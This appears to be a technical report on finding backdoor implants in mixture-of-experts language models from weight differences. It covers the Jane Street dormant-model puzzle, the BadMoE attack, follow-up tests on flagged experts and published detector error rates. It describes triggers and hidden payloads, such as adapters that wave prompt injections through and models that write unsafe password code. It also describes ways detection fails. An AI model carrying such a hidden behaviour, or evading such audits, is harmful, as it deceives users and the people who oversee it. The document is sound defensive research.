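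The current version of BadMoE leaves the router frozen, although Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as changing the router too. An unchanged router therefore does not rule out an implant in the experts.

### The Jane Street puzzle

The best public test of weight forensics on a full-size mixture-of-experts model is the puzzle that Jane Street launched in February 2026. Entrants did not know what the organisers had hidden in the three DeepSeek-V3 models. They could download the weights or use an online service that returned the models' replies and internal activations. They could also practise on a small warm-up model. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an entrant's account, traces that model to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

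*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another entrant, summarises the organisers' results. About 15 people solved the warm-up, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi and whose payload was the golden ratio spelled out in English. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of model 1. When the user entered a grid of dots and capital Os, the model worked out the grid's next state in the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Nobody fully identified the implants in models 2 and 3.

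#### What had changed

Only three attention matrices per layer had changed in the large models, and the experts were unchanged. Two of the three compute queries, the vectors that determine what information a token draws from earlier tokens. The first, q_a_proj, compresses the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 1,536, and the second, q_b_proj, expands the result into separate queries for 128 attention heads, which work in parallel. The third, o_proj, combines the heads' outputs into an update to the token's vector. Together these matrices hold about 1.5% of the model's parameters.

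Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, counted 485 changed tensors out of 90,427 in model 2. Editing three matrices in each of 61 layers would change only 183 tensors, or 366 with their scaling factors. The other accounts mention no changes outside these matrices, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

The changes within the attention layers were large. Kruger found that q_b_proj had changed by 30% in layer 3 of model 2 and by 38% in layer 6 of model 1, while instruction tuning changed the weights of Altaf's dense models by 1–13%. The changes were also concentrated mostly in one direction. According to zxsimon, the strongest direction held 60–83% of the squared norm of the q_a_proj deltas, compared with about 0.14% for random noise in a matrix of this shape and 4–8% in Altaf's clean fine-tunes.

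This concentration may result more from the training method than from the implant. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change in each matrix to a small number of directions, and Kruger believed that the organisers had used LoRA. A LoRA fine-tune without an implant could therefore look similar, and none of these entrants reports how concentrated the delta from such a fine-tune would be in the same matrices.

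The size of the change also did not reliably indicate the trigger. In all three models, zxsimon found the largest delta norm in layer 0, where the strongest direction matched the special marker that opens the assistant's turn. Any fine-tuning on conversations might produce this result.

#### Three readings of the same weights

To find out which inputs the changes responded to, several entrants compared the strongest input directions of the deltas with the model's token vectors. For model 1, they reached completely different conclusions.

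*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes a comparison of the strongest weight directions in different layers, made on the last day of the contest after an unsuccessful month of work with the activations. The directions in layers 3, 4 and 5 were similar, and their top tokens were full of "O" and ".O". Google's Gemini was given lists of these tokens and soon suggested an explanation. The models were then given a small grid of dots and Os. Model 1 counted the neighbours of each cell and printed the next position, while model 2 only described the shape. When "Solve this:" was added above the grid, model 1 stopped computing the next position.

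zxsimon found tokens to do with clean energy. Layer 58 pointed to "renewable" in English and Chinese, layer 59 to "clean" and "energy", and layers 36 and 41 to the atmosphere and the climate. Model 2 seemed to be about mathematical proofs and model 3 about refusals. These themes looked coherent, but for model 1 the theme had nothing to do with the answer.

Kruger's analysis of model 1 produced the right tokens, but he discarded them. The output contained many dots, Os and fragments of Chinese characters, which he took for background noise. He kept "October" because it looked more meaningful, and concluded that the trigger was a date in October 2025. In March he announced that he had solved all three models. When the organisers published the results on 12 May, he withdrew all his solutions and explained what had gone wrong. He notes that the organisers listed this way of reading the weights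 as one of three winning approaches.

A coherent list of tokens is weaker evidence than it looks, because words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. A direction that happens to lie close to one of them will also be close to the others, so a match with both "renewable" and its Chinese translation should count as one coincidence. With 61 layers and 129,280 tokens, some directions will probably resemble a recognisable topic by chance. Repeating the analysis on a clean fine-tune of the same base would show how often this happens and which tokens are background noise.

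The successful reading also came from early layers, where a token's vector is still close to its embedding, and three neighbouring layers gave the same result. zxsimon's clean-energy tokens came from the middle and end of the model. There he compared the directions with the vectors the model uses to predict the next token, so the tokens might have reflected typical output rather than a trigger. Most importantly, the Game of Life reading led to a simple prompt that anyone could try, and the result was unmistakable.

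#### Amplifying the change

Some entrants also ran models in which they had exaggerated the difference from the base:

W(amplified) = W(base) + α × ΔW

Setting α = 1 gives the suspect model, and larger values amplify whatever the fine-tuning added. The idea is that an ordinary prompt may slightly resemble the trigger, and amplifying the model's response can make the payload appear without the trigger.

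This worked well on the warm-up model, which began to write out the golden ratio at an α of about 5, even with an empty prompt. Lower values gave less consistent results, and at 10 the output was mostly gibberish. Once zxsimon knew the payload, he could search for inputs that produced it, and the ones he found contained words such as "pi" and "digit". The official trigger was the digits of pi, though the organisers said a general mention of pi was often enough.

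Amplification was misleading on the large models. When zxsimon amplified all three attention matrices, he got encyclopedia-like text in various languages. He then amplified only q_b_proj and o_proj in model 3 by a factor of ten, and 40% of the outputs filled with the token "REF". Similar experiments suggested that the payload was "ODE" in model 1 and "Secret" in model 2.

He then tested these candidates with sensible controls. His trigger search failed when he looked for one model's payload in another model or in the original DeepSeek-V3. Even so, the real payload of model 1 was the Game of Life. The controls could show that the behaviour came from the altered weights, but not that the organisers intended it. The organisers have not revealed the answer for model 3, so "REF" may still be part of its implant.

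Kruger wrote afterwards that amplification would have revealed the Game of Life unambiguously. That seems too optimistic, because zxsimon amplified model 1 and didn't find it. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* suggests that the method may suit feed-forward changes better than attention changes, which affect where information goes. If so, amplification might work better on an implant in the experts, but the puzzle did not include one.

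Entrants who relied on the models' replies had similar trouble with false positives. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking model 1 for a function to check a user's login. The code compared plain-text passwords when the system message gave the year as 2025, and hashed ones, which is safer, when it gave 2026. This behaviour was unrelated to the official trigger, although it looked like a date-triggered implant, and a system message that only said "Hello" also led to the unsafe version. The organisers' own list of false positives includes German text from model 3 and models that identify themselves as Claude when greeted by that name.

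### What to scan besides the experts

Most of these implants lie partly or wholly outside the routed experts, so the scan should also cover the rest of the model. This adds little work, since the routed experts make up nearly all of a model like DeepSeek-V3. Most of the parts outside the routed experts also divide into similar pieces that an analyst can compare.

| Part of the model | Pieces to compare in DeepSeek-V3 | Implants described here |
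|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 256 per layer | BadMoE, BadEdit, BadSwitch |
| Router | 256 rows per layer | Load hijack |
| Attention | 128 heads per layer | Jane Street models, BadMoE |
| Token embeddings | 129,280 rows | None |
| Shared expert | One per layer | None |

Attention heads are the closest equivalent to experts. Each has its own 192 rows of q_b_proj and its own block of columns in o_proj, and all the heads in a layer have the same shape. In layer 6 of model 1, Kruger found that one head of q_b_proj had changed by 180% of its original size, while the whole matrix had changed by 38%. If all the heads started at about the same size, this head changed roughly five times as much as the others typically did. Kruger's theory about the trigger was wrong, but this measurement does not depend on it. All the heads share the compressing matrix q_a_proj, so an analyst can only compare it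 with the same matrix in other layers.

The embeddings are worth including even though none of these attacks targets them. Each token has its own row, so a change designed for one trigger word could affect only a few of the 129,280 rows. Rare tokens need a separate comparison group because they receive little training. A special marker that first appears during instruction tuning may have a very large delta without any tampering.

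Scanning more parts also means testing more values, but this hardly raises the threshold. One score for each attention head and each embedding row would add about 137,000 scores to the 282,112 from the experts and routers. Under a normal distribution, the threshold for a 5% chance of any false alarm would rise from about 5.2 to 5.3 standard deviations. The larger problem is that each part needs its own clean null, since the normal range for experts doesn't show how much an attention head or embedding usually changes.

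## Following up a flagged expert

Most flagged experts will have an ordinary explanation, so the follow-up starts with checks that need only the weight files and a desktop computer. Running the model comes later because it takes far more computation, and usually far more memory, than the scan did. The table gives rough estimates for DeepSeek-V3, with computation shown as a multiple of the amount needed to find all the singular values of the routed experts.

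| Step | Does the model have to run? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check the files and the expert's base version | No | Minutes |
| Compare sibling releases | No | A 0.7-terabyte download and a scan for each release |
| Find the inputs that reach the expert | Yes | About 22 times the computation |
| Restore or silence the expert | Yes | About 230 times the computation |

The estimate for finding inputs assumes a million tokens of text. The last row assumes half a million tokens for each of 21 runs: one with the suspect model unchanged, one with the flagged expert altered, and 19 with other experts altered for comparison. A server that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second could process all of that in about 13 minutes, though generating replies would take longer. The main expense is access to a machine with enough memory.

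### Errors and ordinary causes

The analyst should first repeat the measurement by downloading the expert's tensors again, comparing their checksums, converting them with separately written code and checking that the experts are numbered the same way in both files.

The number format should also be checked, because it can determine where a change shows up. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes small updates to two 120-billion-parameter models. In the 16-bit model, the shared experts carried 43% of the change, measured by squared norm. In the 4-bit model, the shared experts did not change, and the share carried by one group of input matrices rose from 52% to 78%. The same effect could make a routed expert stand out, because some compression methods give sensitive experts more bits than the rest, and a small change might then be visible only in those experts.

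If the measurement holds up, the analyst should look at the same expert in the base checkpoint. If it was already extreme there, as a super expert would be, that explains an unusual norm in the later release but not a large delta.

The expert could also be an outlier because it handles a rare language or notation, or because the router sent it many tokens during post-training. The developer's documentation may list languages or tools that the tuning added, and the delta's strongest input direction may point to matching tokens. Confirming either explanation requires running the model.

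### Sibling releases

If the developer has published several versions of a model, the analyst can scan each one to see whether the same expert stands out. An expert that is unusual in the base model and every later release probably became so during pretraining. If it is unusual in only one release, the training stage that produced that release is the more likely cause.

Agreement between releases is weaker evidence than it looks, because later releases inherit changes from earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues list four related OLMoE releases: the base, a supervised fine-tune, a preference-trained version and the final instruct model. If supervised fine-tuning changed one expert unusually, all three later releases will show the same outlier when compared with the base. Subtracting each release's weights from those of the next separates the changes made at each stage. Fine-tunes that other people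 made from the same base are more independent. If the expert stands out in those too, the cause is probably how the base model ordinarily uses it.

The size of the delta is hard to compare between releases. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares dense base models with their instruct versions. It finds changes 10 to 20 times as large in the Llama 3.2 models as in Mistral's, and suggests that the training recipe is responsible. The ratio of each expert's delta to its layer's median is therefore a better basis for comparison.

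### What the expert processes

The next step is to run text through the model and record what reaches the flagged expert. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that the router can select an expert that then contributes almost nothing. They therefore score each token x by the size of the expert's contribution:

score = g(x) × ‖E(x)‖

Here g(x) is the routing weight and E(x) is the expert's output. Each passage gets the score of its highest-scoring token. The researchers gave a language model the 20 highest-scoring passages for an expert and the tokens that the expert promoted most strongly, and asked it to describe the expert's role in one sentence. A second model then used the description to tell passages that activated the expert from passages that activated its siblings. The second model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was above 0.8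 for most experts in the three models they tested.

Some of these experts were very specialised. One in Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to Iranian provinces, counties and districts. OLMoE had one that completed the rules of role-playing games and another that closed brackets in LaTeX. A strange speciality is therefore not suspicious by itself. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as tentative and testing them.

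An investigator can test the traffic explanation by comparing each expert's token counts in the base and suspect checkpoints, but some shift is normal. Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning leaves a pattern of expert use characteristic of the training data, even when the routers stay frozen. The pattern was stronger when they tuned the attention layers, probably because this changes the vectors that reach the routers.

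Looking at inputs is better for finding innocent explanations than for exposing an implant. Ordinary text does not contain the trigger, so a description based on it will cover only the expert's ordinary work, which an altered expert can still do. Usage can look normal even with the trigger present. In the BadMoE experiments, Wang and colleagues analysed 800 film reviews that all contained the trigger, and the routers still chose the altered experts less often than the median expert. The trigger had only two tokens, so it added little to an expert's total traffic.

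The analyst can make the test more sensitive by using tokens to which the weight delta responds strongly. Placing these tokens in ordinary sentences will show whether they reach the expert and how large its output becomes.

This step does not necessarily require a GPU server. If the text is prepared in advance, a program can load one layer, pass all the text through it, save the resulting vectors and then load the next. For a million tokens in DeepSeek-V3, the saved vectors take up about 14 gigabytes in 16-bit form. A desktop computer that sustains 10¹² operations per second would run those tokens through the whole model in about 21 hours, and it could stop earlier, at the flagged expert's layer. This method is impractical for generating replies, because each new token would require loading all the layers again.

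### Restoring or silencing the expert

To test whether the expert causes a behaviour, the analyst alters the expert and checks whether the output changes. Restoring its base weights undoes only what later training changed. Silencing it also removes its normal contribution to the output, but does not require a base checkpoint. The analyst can silence an expert by setting its output to zero, or by lowering its router score so far that the router picks another expert.

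Altering a harmless expert can also have visible effects. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that silencing one ordinary expert cut the probability of "brain" as the next word after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The analyst therefore needs to repeat the test on untouched experts, or at least unflagged ones if tuning changed them all. These controls should come from the same layer and process similar amounts of text. With 19 controls, a harmless but otherwise comparable flagged expert has a one-in-twenty chance of producing the largest effect.

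Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, show how large the difference from controls can be. They identified experts that a model seemed to need for a particular factual question, then silenced about 20 of roughly 6,000 at once. GLM-4.5-Air lost 48.0% of its correct answers, compared with 5.0% for random sets of the same size. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 35.5% and 4.4%. Both models lost only about 7% when the silenced experts were those identified for a different question, so the effect was mostly specific to the question.

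Wang and colleagues ran the clearest test on a known implant. They gave each of three models 200 triggered inputs and counted how often the payload appeared. They then restored the clean weights of the two altered experts or set those experts' outputs to zero, and did the same to two other experts as a control. They left the altered attention matrices in place.

| Payloads in 200 inputs | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
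|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered, no intervention | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Triggered, altered experts restored | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered, altered experts silenced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered, other experts restored | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Triggered, other experts silenced | 197 | 198 | 199 |
| Clean, routed through altered experts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attack success fell from 98.0–99.5% to zero (95% confidence interval 0–1.9%), while the same operations on other experts changed almost nothing. The payload therefore depended on the altered experts, and the attention changes alone could not produce it.

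For the last row, the researchers used clean inputs and forced the router to choose the altered experts at positions matching those of a trigger. They kept the number of selected experts and their total weight the same. No payload appeared, so routing tokens to these experts was not enough to produce it. The token vectors probably also had to carry information from the trigger.

A test that shows no effect is harder to interpret, because other experts may compensate. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed up to seven of the eight experts that OLMoE had chosen for a token. In the layers they tested between 0 and 9, this raised the average prediction loss by less than 0.083, whereas removing two experts in the final layer raised it by 0.155. Silencing a single early expert may therefore change very little even if the expert was contributing. In 60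 tests across three models, statistics such as usage and output size did not reliably predict which experts mattered for a given token, so an analyst cannot rely on them to predict the effect of silencing one.

The result can also depend on the choice of text and measure. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) silenced six groups of 16 experts in Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model. They wrote down beforehand which language or ability each group should affect, and compared the results with those for random groups of 16. Only the Arabic group passed their strictest test. Silencing the Spanish group seemed to affect only Spanish on one set of texts, but also harmed Arabic on another. Silencing the code group made the model worse at predicting the text of programming problems, but had no measured effect on its ability to solve them.

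That study ran on one B200 processor for less than 30 hours because it used a 4-bit version of the model. Repeating the tests at 16 bits took eight A100s and gave nearly identical results, except that the Spanish group narrowly failed a looser test it had narrowly passed at 4 bits. A 4-bit copy may be good enough for a first round of tests. The BadMoE implant in Mixtral also had a 99% attack success rate after compression to 4 bits.

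### Working without the trigger

Wang and colleagues could see the payload disappear because they had the trigger. An outside evaluator usually lacks the trigger and can see only how restoring or silencing an expert changes the model's behaviour on the inputs they try. In the BadMoE models, the payload appeared once in 2,464 trigger-free inputs for DeepSeek-MoE and never for the other two models. An evaluator who restored the right experts and ran the same inputs would have seen almost no change in the payload, and the changes they did see would mostly have come from undoing ordinary fine-tuning.

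Testing additional ordinary prompts does not solve this. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts produces the payload, the evaluator can be 95% confident that less than about 0.03% of prompts of that kind would produce it. A trigger that never occurs in such prompts could still produce the payload every time it is used.

The analyst can learn more by comparing next-token probabilities before and after restoring the expert, and reading the inputs where they differ most. These inputs may be close to a trigger or just reveal the expert's speciality. The analyst can also find candidate inputs by checking how the delta responds to individual tokens, or by amplifying the delta. Once an input reliably produces strange behaviour, restoration becomes a much stronger test. If the behaviour disappears when the analyst restores the flagged expert but remains when they restore the controls, the behaviour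 depends on what tuning changed in that expert.

An evaluator who cannot settle the matter could restore only the flagged experts from a trusted base, if one is available. This should do much less damage than switching off every little-used expert as a precaution. When Wang and colleagues tried switching them all off to disable their own implants, attack success fell to zero, but the average rating of Mixtral's answers dropped from 5.89 to 3.27 out of 10, and OLMoE's score for summarising dialogues fell from 31.6 to 5.9.

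### When the trace is not the mechanism

Restoration can also fail after a scan has correctly found signs of an implant. When Khilar restored every scanned weight in the small dense model, attack success stayed at 0.97. Further tests located the behaviour in roughly the first eight layers, where it was duplicated enough that no block of four layers was essential. In another model, training had destroyed the backdoor, but the weights still contained evidence of its trigger.

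The two experiments differ in how the researchers installed the implants. Wang and colleagues trained only two experts and the attention matrices, so the payload could only be in those weights. Khilar installed the ordinary backdoors by training all the transformer layers, which allowed duplicate mechanisms to form. Full fine-tuning of a mixture-of-experts model might spread an implant in the same way, though neither experiment tested that. If restoring one expert has no effect, the analyst can restore all the flagged experts together, then the whole layer, then groups of layers.

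A trace can be useful even if the implant does not depend on it. For each of six backdoored models, Khilar deleted from the prompts the token that the weights had revealed. Average attack success fell from 1.00 to 0.05, with no loss of accuracy on clean prompts.

### Wording the finding

A finding should state which files the evaluators compared, how many tests they ran and which explanations they excluded. For example, a report on a hypothetical scan might read:

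The evaluators compared all routed experts in the release with the published base, both in FP8, using 19 statistics per expert. Expert 17 in layer 10 had the highest of the 282,112 scores, and its score was higher than any in 19 clean fine-tunes of the same base. Repeating the conversion gave the same result, and the expert was ordinary in the base. It mainly processes chemical names, but its traffic does not explain the size of the change. Restoring its base weights changed 3 of 1,000 answers, within the range for 19 control experts. The evaluators found no trigger or payload.

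The flagged expert is an unexplained outlier. Calling it an implant would require at least a reproducible trigger and payload, and even those would not show that someone put them there deliberately.

When judging whether a result could be due to chance, an evaluator should also count the tests run during the follow-up. In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues ran 20 tests of whether a statistic predicted an expert's importance, and one gave a p-value of 0.048, which is about what chance alone would produce in that many tests. An evaluator who tries several experts, text collections and measures, and reports only the most striking result, can easily make a harmless expert look suspicious. Writing down the controls and the measure before testing the flagged expert helps to prevent this.

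A scan that finds no outliers needs equally careful wording, because the checkpoint may still contain an implant. The implant may be in the router or attention matrices, as in the load-hijack attack and the Jane Street models. It may also be too weak to exceed the threshold, or present in both checkpoints and therefore missing from the delta. It would be better to report that no routed expert exceeded the threshold, and to list the parts the scan left out and the smallest change it could have detected. Evaluators can estimate that size by adding artificial changes of increasing strength to a copy of an expert and noting when the scan starts to flag it.

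## How reliable weight-only detection has proved

No published study appears to give error rates for a per-expert scan of a mixture-of-experts model. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' comparison of the BadMoE implant with clean fine-tuning, in which the implant changed the chosen experts more in only three of six settings. The available measurements come from dense models and from adapters, small add-on files that store a LoRA fine-tune's changes separately from the base model.

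Most of these tests are small, so a perfect score can overstate a detector's reliability. If a detector raises no false alarms on 50 clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. With six clean models, the upper limit is 39%.

### The TrojAI programme

The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. Research teams built detectors, and separate evaluators ran them on hidden test models. In the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the analyst has a set of reference models. It became much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of an implant were too faint to stand out statistically. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find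 an input that activates the implant, needed far more computation but was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially on larger models.

Detectors that worked on image classifiers often failed on language models, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. This is a reason to be cautious about applying results from dense models to experts.

TrojAI also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that association much like a deliberate trigger. These "natural trojans" make false alarms harder to count, because a detector that flags a clean model may have found a real weakness that arose unintentionally.

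### Perfect scores on adapters, and a fall at 7 billion parameters

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, achieved the cleanest result. They trained adapters for three dense models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each adapter's change to each of the four attention matrices in one layer, they computed the norm, three statistics of the spectrum, and the kurtosis, which shows whether a few entries are unusually large. They fitted a separate classifier for each model on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, and none of the three made an error when tested on 50 more of each.

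The test conditions were favourable because the clean adapters came from four of the eight datasets used for calibration, and the implanted ones came from the same two kinds of attack. The result shows that a classifier can recognise new copies of a familiar implant, but an analyst facing an unknown implant has no set of 100 examples to learn from.

The scores for single statistics are more useful for planning an expert scan. The researchers report them as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen implanted adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The Frobenius norm averaged only 0.57–0.61 across the four matrices. The best statistic differed by model. It was the largest singular value's share of the total in Qwen (0.83), kurtosis in Llama (0.98) and spectral entropy in Gemma (0.82).

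*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) examined adapters that taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. In the backdoored adapters, a citation of an internet standard made the model label any prompt as harmless. Each adapter modified 196 matrices, and the spread of the norms across them separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones. Measures of how concentrated the spectrum was did little better than chance.

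So the better signal was the shape of the change in one study and its size in the other. An analyst can't predict from either study which will work better on an expert, and choosing the better statistic after seeing the correct answers makes a detector look more reliable than it is.

The separation also disappeared in a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B. With four clean and 19 implanted adapters, the AUC of the same statistic fell from 1.000 to 0.645. The best of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried reached 0.697. With the threshold set at the highest score among the clean adapters, it detected 9 of the 19 implants.

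In the larger model, each training run's random seed affected the norms more than the implant did. The implant shifted the statistic by only 0.26 standard deviations of the clean adapters, compared with 4.2 in the smaller model. Its absolute effect was about a ninth as large, while the variation among clean adapters was roughly twice as large.

Measuring experts separately is meant to keep a local change from getting lost in the whole model, but dilution over more matrices cannot explain Lelle's result, because the adapters modified 196 matrices in each model. If larger models can learn an implant with smaller changes everywhere, measuring each expert separately will not restore the signal.

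Thresholds did not transfer either. Lelle calibrated the detector on LoRA adapters of rank 16, where rank is the number of directions in which an adapter can change each matrix. The same threshold missed every implant at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. On Llama 3.2 1B, the statistic that had worked on the small Qwen model had an AUC of 0.556, while the average norm perfectly separated three clean adapters from three implanted ones. With so few adapters, a statistic unrelated to the implants would separate the groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, so a perfect score is not surprising when a researcher compares many statistics.

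### Calibrating against clean fine-tunes

Khilar gives the most detailed account of how to build a clean null. How strongly a delta responds to each token mostly reflects the base model, as the correlation of 0.78 between two clean fine-tunes showed, so he standardises the response to each token k:

z(k) = (response(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the response to the same token among clean models. Khilar takes five clean fine-tunes, which form ten pairs, and measures the response using the difference between the two models in each pair. He then subtracts a sixth clean fine-tune, rather than the base model, from the suspect, so that changes common to most fine-tunes tend to cancel. A token's final score is its highest z across the early attention and feed-forward blocks he scans.

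In a test on three implants, ranking tokens by standardised score recovered all three triggers, while ranking them by raw response recovered none. Khilar then committed to the method in writing before applying it to new triggers. It ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first in all 14 ordinary implants, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The implants came from separate training runs but used only six trigger phrases, so the evidence is a little weaker than the count suggests. The models had also learned decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but had no payload, and the method still ranked the trigger first.

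The same scores can show whether a model has an implant at all. Khilar took the highest z in each model and set the threshold at the largest value from clean models kept out of the calibration. Every model with an implant exceeded it, but so did two of six clean models, which he had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The clean null contained no models like those two. When he rescaled every delta to the typical norm of a clean one, the method gave no false alarms and still detected every implant in that test.

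Khilar also tried to correct for some parts of a model varying more between clean fine-tunes than others, by dividing each part's score by the highest value that a clean model had produced there. This correction reduced recovery of ordinary triggers from eight of eight to three of eight. The parts that changed most in clean fine-tuning also held the strongest traces of the trigger, so the division suppressed those traces along with the normal variation. Dividing each expert's delta by that expert's usual variation could likewise hide an implant in an expert that normally changes a lot.

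All of Khilar's counted results come from models with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters, trained on one artificial task with the trigger in an eighth of the examples. The results also assume that the attacker does not know the detection method, since attackers who knew it defeated it.

### Harmless models that look implanted

Some clean fine-tunes are better controls than others. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained their controls on the same prompts as the implanted models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, much like Khilar's, looks for tokens that the changed weights respond to. It ranked the trigger as high in the control as in the implanted model, so a high rank showed that the model had learned to notice the phrase, but not that the phrase activated an implanted behaviour.

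A second method instead reads the payload by translating the strongest output directions of the weight changes into tokens, using a matrix fitted on the base model. The researchers tested it on six implanted versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a dense model, and on a stealthier variant of each. In 11 of the 12 cases, the first ten tokens included a word that named the hidden behaviour. This is encouraging at 4 billion parameters, but it is not a detection rate, because the researchers chose the words to look for in advance. An auditor would have to recognise the important word without that help.

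Tanveer tested a simpler rule that flags a model if a row of weights has changed much more than the others, or if the change is concentrated in a few directions. It flagged two implanted versions of Llama-3.2-3B, with maximum z-scores of 20.43 and 14.64 against a threshold of 3. It also flagged a harmless fine-tune, which reached 14.08 even though it had only half as many training examples.

A closely matched control can make the comparison more informative. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies implants that make hidden tool calls, measures how far each tensor's weight distribution has moved from the base model's. At both model sizes tested, the implanted model had moved further than a benign one trained with the same recipe and data, without the poisoned half. The difference remained when both had trained for the same number of steps. But a company checking a downloaded model could not make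 this comparison, because it would need the implanter's training data.

### Detectors that run the model

Tanveer's full scanner, Neural Sentinel, adds tests of the model's behaviour and can work without a reference. He applied it to five implanted and 17 clean models. It labelled four of the implanted ones "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious".

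The scanner's accuracy depends on which labels count as a flag. It gave the stronger label to four of five implants and no clean models, but counting both labels would catch all five implants and flag every clean model too. Weight anomalies alone could not produce the stronger label, which required suspicious output, such as a request to open a program. Tanveer had also refined the rules on some of the same models, so the counts probably overstate the scanner's accuracy.

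Microsoft's scanner also runs the model, prompting it with special tokens from its chat format. This can make the model repeat fragments of the data used to train the implant, which the scanner then searches for possible triggers. According to Khilar, the scanner found 36 of 41 implants with no false alarms, and he treats this as the standard a weight-only method has to meet.

Not every implant leaks in this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a Harry Potter implant for which only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the hidden behaviour. Tanveer ran a similar leak test on his two implanted Llama models. The payload appeared in 31 of 39 outputs from the model trained on poisoned data, and in none from the model whose weights were edited directly. The weight comparison had flagged both models, so the two approaches can miss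 different things.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a much larger test set, with about 800 implanted models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and clean controls. They assume the auditor knows what kind of behaviour to look for but has no trusted reference model. Their best method inserts candidate tokens into about 150 prompts and ranks them by how often the behaviour appears. It identified the trigger wherever the implant worked well, while three gradient-based searches never did.

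That success relied on a list of about 24,000 candidates that always included the real trigger, and testing them all takes some 3.6 million prompts per model. None of the methods reliably found every implant. Hughes and colleagues also analysed how the implanted behaviour depends on the weights, and report that this greatly reduced the number of false triggers. Their analysis may be a useful second step after a search, but it does not provide an error rate for scanning weights alone.

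Weight differences can also help detect backdoor triggers while a model is in use. *Watch the Weights* (2025) finds the main directions in which the weights changed from the base model and flags any prompt whose internal activations align unusually closely with them. The method caught 93–100% of triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal ones. It doesn't have to find the trigger, which is the hardest part of the problem, because the user supplies it. However, the check comes too late for someone deciding whether to install the model.

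Behavioural tests were also more reliable across model sizes in Lelle's study. A detector that compares the adapter's answers to a set of test phrases used the same threshold on the larger Qwen as on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, it flagged all six implanted adapters in the test and passed the one clean adapter.

The table lists the main counts. Lelle set the thresholds on the same clean adapters that appear in the last column, so the zeros there were guaranteed.

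| Test | Models | Runs the suspect? | Implants flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapters, three models of 2–3 billion | No | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Lelle, small model | Adapters, 1.5 billion | No | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Lelle, larger model | Adapters, 7 billion | No | 9 of 19 | 0 of 4 |
| Khilar, rescaled | Dense, under 0.5 billion | No | All | 0 of 6 |
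| Tanveer, weight rule | Dense, 3 billion | No | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Tanveer, stronger label | Mixed | Yes | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 |
| Microsoft | 0.27–14 billion | Yes | 36 of 41 | None reported |

### What carries over to experts

Having sibling experts to compare is an advantage. If someone fine-tunes at a quarter of the usual learning rate, all the experts' deltas should shrink by a similar factor, so the ratio of each delta to the layer's median should hardly change. That would avoid the kind of false alarm that Khilar had to correct by rescaling. It might also remove some of the variation between random seeds that hid the implants in Lelle's larger model, if a seed affects the whole layer in much the same way.

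Sibling experts cannot replace clean fine-tunes as a baseline, because siblings do different jobs and only other fine-tunes can show how often harmless training changes one expert far more than the rest. The best comparison would use both, dividing each expert's weight change by its layer's median change and comparing that ratio with the same expert's ratio in several clean fine-tunes.

Comparing sibling experts might also help with reading triggers. All experts in a layer receive the same token vectors, so an analyst could compare one expert's response to a token with those of the other 255, which would remove some of the pattern that comes from the base model. Nobody seems to have tested this, and an expert's ordinary speciality would stand out too.

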